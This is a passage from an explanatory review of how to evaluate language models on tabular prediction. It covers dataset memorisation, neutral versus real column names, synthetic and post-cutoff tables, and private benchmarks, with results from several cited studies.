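Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did something close to this with the model from *TabLLM*, assigning neutral names to the columns in 24 different ways. With no labelled rows, the real names beat their main set of neutral names by an average of 0.088 in AUC over nine tables, and the average advantage was positive for all 24 assignments. For four of the nine tables, however, the real names looked helpful against some assignments and harmful against others, although only one of these reversals was clearly more than noise. An evaluator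 who tested one of those four tables with a single set of neutral names could have drawn either conclusion.

Their results also show why the codes should be neutral. On a table of German loan applicants, replacing the real column names with neutral ones changed the AUC by only 0.003, while attaching the real names to the wrong columns lowered it by 0.066. The larger drop therefore came from wrong names misleading the model, rather than from the loss of helpful ones. Some of the losses from shuffled names in the older experiments may have the same explanation.

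The advantage of real names shrank from 0.088 with no labelled rows to 0.007 with 512. Sheem and colleagues' explanation is that with enough labelled rows, the model can learn from them much of what it would have learned from the names. Kumar and colleagues' inflation abstracts show the same pattern, so an evaluator can look for a shrinking advantage as a sign of general knowledge.

### Which control isolates which cause?

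The table below matches each cause with the pattern it should produce and the comparison that best isolates it. Unequal headroom can make a loss look like an effect of recall, although it doesn't cause the loss.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the dataset | Accuracy falls after tiny changes to digits or identifiers, but only on tables the model has seen | The same tiny changes on a similar table that the model can't have seen |
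| General knowledge | Accuracy falls on new tables too once names or units are gone, and the loss shrinks with more labelled rows | Several sets of synonyms against several sets of neutral codes, on a table too new to recall |
| Lost information | Classical baselines also lose accuracy, or a person who knows the subject can't answer from the prompt | Baselines trained on the altered table, a human reader, and at least one example of every class |
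| Format | Scores move in both directions, even on random numbers | Many random renamings and orderings, with the spread reported |
| Unequal headroom | The largest losses occur wherever the starting score was highest, whether or not the table is famous | Famous and obscure tables with similar starting scores |

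## Using synthetic or newly released tables instead

Some of these controls need a table that the model cannot have seen, and an evaluator who has one may not need the well-known table.

A synthetic or newly released table is a better choice than a disguised one when the model can still name the disguised dataset, or when the changes needed to hide it also lower the scores of classical baselines. Both problems are nearly unavoidable with Iris, because its subject and its shape both identify it, and enough noise to hide individual flowers would also blur the boundary between *versicolor* and *virginica*. Disguising is also a poor choice when the model can run code, because a program can match the altered rows to a public copy.

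### A synthetic table with a known rule

A program can generate a table from a rule that the evaluator chooses, with as many fresh rows as the test needs. Bordt and colleagues used a very simple rule. Each row x has d features, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, or x ~ N(0, I) for short. The program draws d hidden weights z in the same way and sets the label by the sign of x·z:

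y = 1 if x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + x_d z_d ≥ 0, otherwise y = 0

Suppose there are two features and the weights are 0.8 and −0.5. The row (1.2, 0.4) gives 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76, so its label is 1. The row (−0.3, 1.1) gives −0.24 − 0.55 = −0.79, so its label is 0. The prompt gives the model the rows and labels under names such as X1 and Y, but not the weights. The model cannot have memorised the table, and general knowledge does not help it predict the labels.

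With two features and 20 examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as accurate as logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. As the number of features grew, the language models lost accuracy faster than the classical learners. Bordt and colleagues then fixed the number of features at eight and added examples. GPT-3.5 hardly improved, while GPT-4 improved steadily and roughly matched the nearest-neighbour classifier at 200 examples. Logistic regression needed fewer examples than GPT-4 to reach the same accuracy.

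Some loss with more features is unavoidable, because the same 20 rows have to determine more weights. A crude learner shows how much. It reverses the sign of every feature in the rows labelled 0, averages all the rows, and uses the result as its estimate of z. If the angle between the estimate and the true z is θ, the learner gets a fraction θ/π of new rows wrong. With n examples, the angle is typically given by

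tan θ ≈ 1.25 × √((d − 1) / n)

With 20 examples, this gives an accuracy of roughly 91% for two features, 80% for eight and 68% for 32. With eight features and 200 examples, accuracy is about 93%. A language model that scores 80% from 20 examples has therefore done respectably if the table has eight features and badly if it has two. The evaluator needs a baseline trained on the same 20 rows to tell these cases apart.

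### Why do extra columns hurt?

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 between 120 and 552 labelled rows, 80% of each table, and asked it to classify the rest in a single reply without tools. They dropped tables that the model seemed to have memorised and tables that no baseline could learn, which left nine real and two synthetic tables for the main analysis. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 matches always choosing the most common class and 1 matches the best classical baseline on the unaltered table. The language model averaged 0.42.

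They tested five possible explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from another in five steps | The model improved less than any baseline and reached only about 0.4 at full separation |
| CSV text hides the columns | Add the answer as an extra column, among up to 60 others | Near-perfect scores at most widths |
| The numbers are too long | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
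| One reply has to contain too many answers | Send the test rows in halves or quarters | 0.42 for the full set, 0.41 for halves and quarters |
| There are too many columns | Mix the features into 1, 2, 4, 8 or more new columns | The model's score fell with width, while the baselines' scores stayed level or rose |

For the last test, Garnelo and Czarnecki made each new column a random weighted sum of all the original ones. From two features a and b, a new column might be 0.3a + 0.8b. Adding more of these columns preserves more of the original information, so a learner that can handle many columns should do at least as well, as all eight baselines did. The language model's score fell by an average of 0.009 per added column, or 0.27 between 2 and 32 columns. Beyond about 16 columns, the model did no better on most tables than always choosing the most common class.

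They repeated the test on 20 synthetic tasks with two features each, spread over as many as 64 columns. The extra columns only recombined the original two features, yet the model's accuracy again fell sharply. These 20 tasks and the 11 tables appear to be the "thirty-one benchmark datasets" in the paper's abstract.

The evidence against the CSV explanation is weaker than the evidence for width. A column of 0s and 1s often stands out among measurements with many decimals, and copying one value from each row is much easier than combining thirty. The model can find a column in CSV text, but another format might still help it combine columns. The mixing in the last test is also unusual, since it leaves no column with a meaning of its own. But the test mixed columns at every width, so mixing alone can't explain why 32 columns were worse than two.

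It is still unclear what the model does with a wide table. On the two-column tasks, its answers matched those of a nearest-neighbour classifier at 91% of the points tested, but on the main tables, none of 252 classical configurations agreed with it on more than 65% of rows.

An evaluator shouldn't rely on a model's own explanation to settle whether it used the examples or its memory. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked the model to state its rule for each of the 20 synthetic tasks, where they knew the right answer. The stated rule matched the data in only six. In four others, the predictions were largely right but the stated rule was wrong.

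### Low scores on wide disguised tables

A low score on a disguised table with many columns may come from weak numerical learning rather than lost recall. GPT-4 scored 0.63 on Adult after the names and units were removed, but a model that had never seen Adult might do just as badly at finding a rule in 20 rows of 14 unnamed columns. In the same format, GPT-4 scored 0.92 on Iris, which has only four columns. It also scored 0.90 on Wine, which has 13, so the number of columns is not the only factor. Wine is probably easier because some of its chemical measurements separate the grape varieties well on their own.

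The evaluator can generate a synthetic table with the same number of columns and examples and similar class frequencies. If the model can't learn a simple rule from that table either, its low score on the disguised table is weak evidence about recall. The evaluator can also cut the disguised table down to the three or four columns that help logistic regression most, choosing them on rows outside the test set. If the model then does well, the number of columns was probably the problem.

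### The limits of invented data

Real tables are messier than Bordt and colleagues' synthetic one. Their columns are correlated and skewed, some values are missing, and many features are categorical. A model could do well on data drawn from independent bell curves and fail on hospital records, or the reverse. A program can reproduce some of these properties, but the evaluator has to decide how much, and the score depends on that choice.

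Generated data isn't always new, either. Many tutorials use scikit-learn's functions for standard shapes, such as two interlocking half-moons, and the same settings and random seed normally produce the same points. A private seed avoids repeating the tutorials' rows, but a model may still recognise the half-moons, so it is safer to generate the data from an unfamiliar rule with random weights.

Asking a language model to invent a realistic table gives the columns meaning again, but the invented patients will reflect what that model has learned about glucose and diabetes, and other language models have probably learned the same things. *Do You Even Need More Data?* includes a set of tables made this way. Given no labelled rows, all the language models matched or beat specialised tabular models on what the paper calls "synthetic counterparts of their own training distribution". Those scores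 could greatly overstate how well the same models would predict real outcomes.

### Data from after the training cutoff

Real data from after the training cutoff keeps its meaning and its mess. Bordt and colleagues show how much the date can matter with a forecasting task. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, the value of a financial series on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. These are GPT-4's average errors, next to those of a baseline that just repeats the last known value:

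| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Baseline, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |
| US dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| NASDAQ | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| MSCI World | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Netflix | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |

On the 2022 data, both models did worse than the baseline on all five series. GPT-4 would have looked like an extraordinary forecaster if it had been tested only on the 2020 data.

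Part of the increase in error could still come from a year that was harder to predict, and the comparison has no baseline for 2020 to show how much. That part can't be large for the NASDAQ, because the index moved by more than 1% a day on average in 2020, so calm markets don't explain an error of 0.07%. The missing baseline matters more for the exchange rates, where the errors are closer together.

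Ordinary tables need a baseline too, because new ones can be harder, as the novel tables in Bordt and colleagues' main experiment were. The evaluator should compare how far the language model is from the baseline in each group of tables, and preferably also match the tables by subject, size and number of columns.

A later edition of an old survey is a convenient match for a well-known table. ACS Income uses a design that Ding and colleagues published in 2021 to produce a table similar to Adult, and its 2022 edition describes people who appear in no older file. The match is imperfect because both tables use a $50,000 threshold, although prices roughly doubled between 1994 and 2022. An income of $50,000 in Adult corresponds to about $99,000 in ACS Income, and many more people now earn over $50,000. Always answering "no" scores 76% on Adult and probably much less on ACS Income, so GPT-4's 78%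 on the newer table may be a better result than its 81% on the older one.

A model tested on a later edition also keeps whatever it learned from earlier ones. If it has learned from Adult that married people with degrees tend to earn more, it can use that on the 2022 survey. This is useful for predicting incomes in 2022, but it is a problem when measuring how much the model learns from 20 examples.

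### How long does a table stay new?

A table released after one model's training cutoff may predate the next model's cutoff, as Spaceship Titanic did for the later version of GPT-4. A claim that a dataset is unseen therefore needs to include the exact model version, its cutoff and the date the table first became public. Even then, a company may have trained the model further on later data, and a model that can search the web has no effective cutoff. The completion tests are therefore worth running on new tables too.

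A recent release date can also mislead, because a new table may be derived from an old one. Kaggle's Playground competitions, for example, often use rows generated by a model that Kaggle trained on an existing public table. The rows are new, but the columns and the relationships between them are not. This may apply to the two synthetic Kaggle tables from 2025 among the newer datasets in *From Prompts to Trees*. If so, a language model could still know the original table, even though the release date rules out recall of the synthetic rows.

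Research papers also spread information about a table. *A method for predicting postpartum depression via an ensemble neural network model* (2025) uses 1,503 questionnaires from Kaggle. It lists the questions, the permitted answers and the numeric code for each answer, such as 1 for "yes", 2 for "sometimes" and 3 for "no". GPT-4 had learned the columns of FICO, and a later model could similarly learn this table's layout from the paper alone. Replacing the answers with the published codes would then do little to disguise the table.

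A method for making new tables stays useful longer than any one table. The American Community Survey is published every year, for example, so an evaluator can rerun the same column-selection code on each new edition. The scores won't be exactly comparable from year to year, which is another reason to retrain the baselines each time.

The safest test labels are outcomes that haven't happened yet. For example, a bank could record a model's predictions of which borrowers will miss a payment in the next six months, then wait to see who does. The model's training data can't contain these outcomes, whatever its cutoff. The drawback is the six-month wait, by the end of which a newer model may have replaced the one tested.

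### Private tables and replication

Private data avoids the wait. The example of the FICO dataset suggests that even requiring users to register can help keep a table's rows out of a model's memory. But a single user could expose the whole table by reposting the file.

Testing can expose a private table, because every prompt sends rows to whoever runs the model. Each prompt omits the label of the row being tested but includes the labels of the examples. If an evaluator has 1,000 rows and draws 20 new examples at random for each of 1,000 queries, each row is sent with its label about 20 times. Drawing the examples from a fixed pool of rows keeps the other labels private. The evaluator also needs either an agreement that the company running the model won't train on the prompts, or a model that runs on the evaluator's own computers. For hospital records, the law may require one of these.

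The greater drawback of a private table is that outsiders can't check the result. Anyone can find the two faulty rows in the UCI copy of Iris because the file is public, but a similar fault in a private table could distort every score without anyone noticing. Other researchers also can't test a new model on the table or try a better baseline.

In *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?*, Çelik and Purucker describe the same conflict for whole benchmarks. TabArena, a public leaderboard with around 50 curated datasets, compares classical learners and specialised tabular models but includes no language models. They argue that a valid comparison with language models would need hidden datasets, which would hinder open research on the other models. They also mention the expense and the lack of results promising enough to justify it.

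Both work for Prior Labs, which makes the tabular model TabPFN, so they have a commercial interest in the view that language models are bad at this task. Garnelo and Czarnecki developed a tabular model called Nexus, so they have a similar interest. Their experiments are still informative, and Bordt and colleagues found the same weakness with many features when they tested different models. An independent benchmark on hidden data would be better evidence than any of these.

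An outside group can partly remedy this by holding the data and running other people's models on it. The group can publish the column descriptions, code and baseline scores straight away, and release the rows when it retires the table. Others can then check the work, but the next round needs a new table.

### Should unseen data keep its names?

If the model can't have seen the table, the column names can't prompt it to recall the rows, so the main reason for hiding them is gone. The names also let the model use its world knowledge, which is part of what a language model offers and may be the main part. Nobody would rename "glucose" to "X2" before asking for a real prediction. Çelik and Purucker write that language models get their best results on tasks with 64 or fewer labelled rows, where understanding the columns helps more than statistical learning.

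They also question whether prediction from so few rows is a real task or an artefact of how researchers build benchmarks. The answer probably depends on the user. A clinic studying a rare disease may have only 20 labelled patients, but a bank with a million past loans should compare the language model with a baseline trained on all of them.

One argument for neutral column names, even in a new table, is that meaningful names can hide whether a model learned anything from the examples, as they did for Hegselmann and colleagues' model on Adult. Meaningful names can also mislead a model when a table contradicts common experience. If a new treatment works best in older patients, a model may still predict the opposite despite the examples. Testing it with neutral names would show whether it can find the pattern.

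The sensitivity to arbitrary names that Liu and colleagues found is not a reason to prefer either relabelled or unseen tables. Meaningful names also vary. One hospital may write "glucose" where another writes "GLU_2H", so tests on unseen data also need several wordings.

Often the best choice is to test prompts both with and without the column names and context. *Do You Even Need More Data?* compares these two versions at different numbers of examples. On an old table, part of the gap between their scores could come from the model recalling the data. On a table released after the training cutoff, the gap mostly reflects how much the meaning of the names and context helps, apart from the effects of format. A synthetic table of the same width then helps to show whether a low score without names comes from the number of columns.

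The right combination of data and disguise depends on the aim:

| Aim | Type of data | Degree of anonymising |
|---|---|---|
| Predict performance on an organisation's own records | Its own recent records, preferably with outcomes still unknown | Keep names, units and class meanings; remove personal identifiers |
| Test whether a model can learn a rule from examples | Synthetic tables with random rules and several widths | Neutral names and labels; there is no dataset to hide |
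| Measure how much the meaning of the columns helps | A real table from after the cutoff | Several sets of synonyms against several sets of neutral codes |
| Find out whether recall inflates a published score | The famous table and a similar unseen one | Small changes to digits and identifiers, then synonyms, on both tables |
| Test whether examples can override prior knowledge | An unseen table with familiar subject matter | Keep the feature names; compare neutral with flipped labels |
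| Compare new models year after year | Hidden tables, or new editions of a regular survey | Keep the names; add a neutral version if learning from examples also matters |
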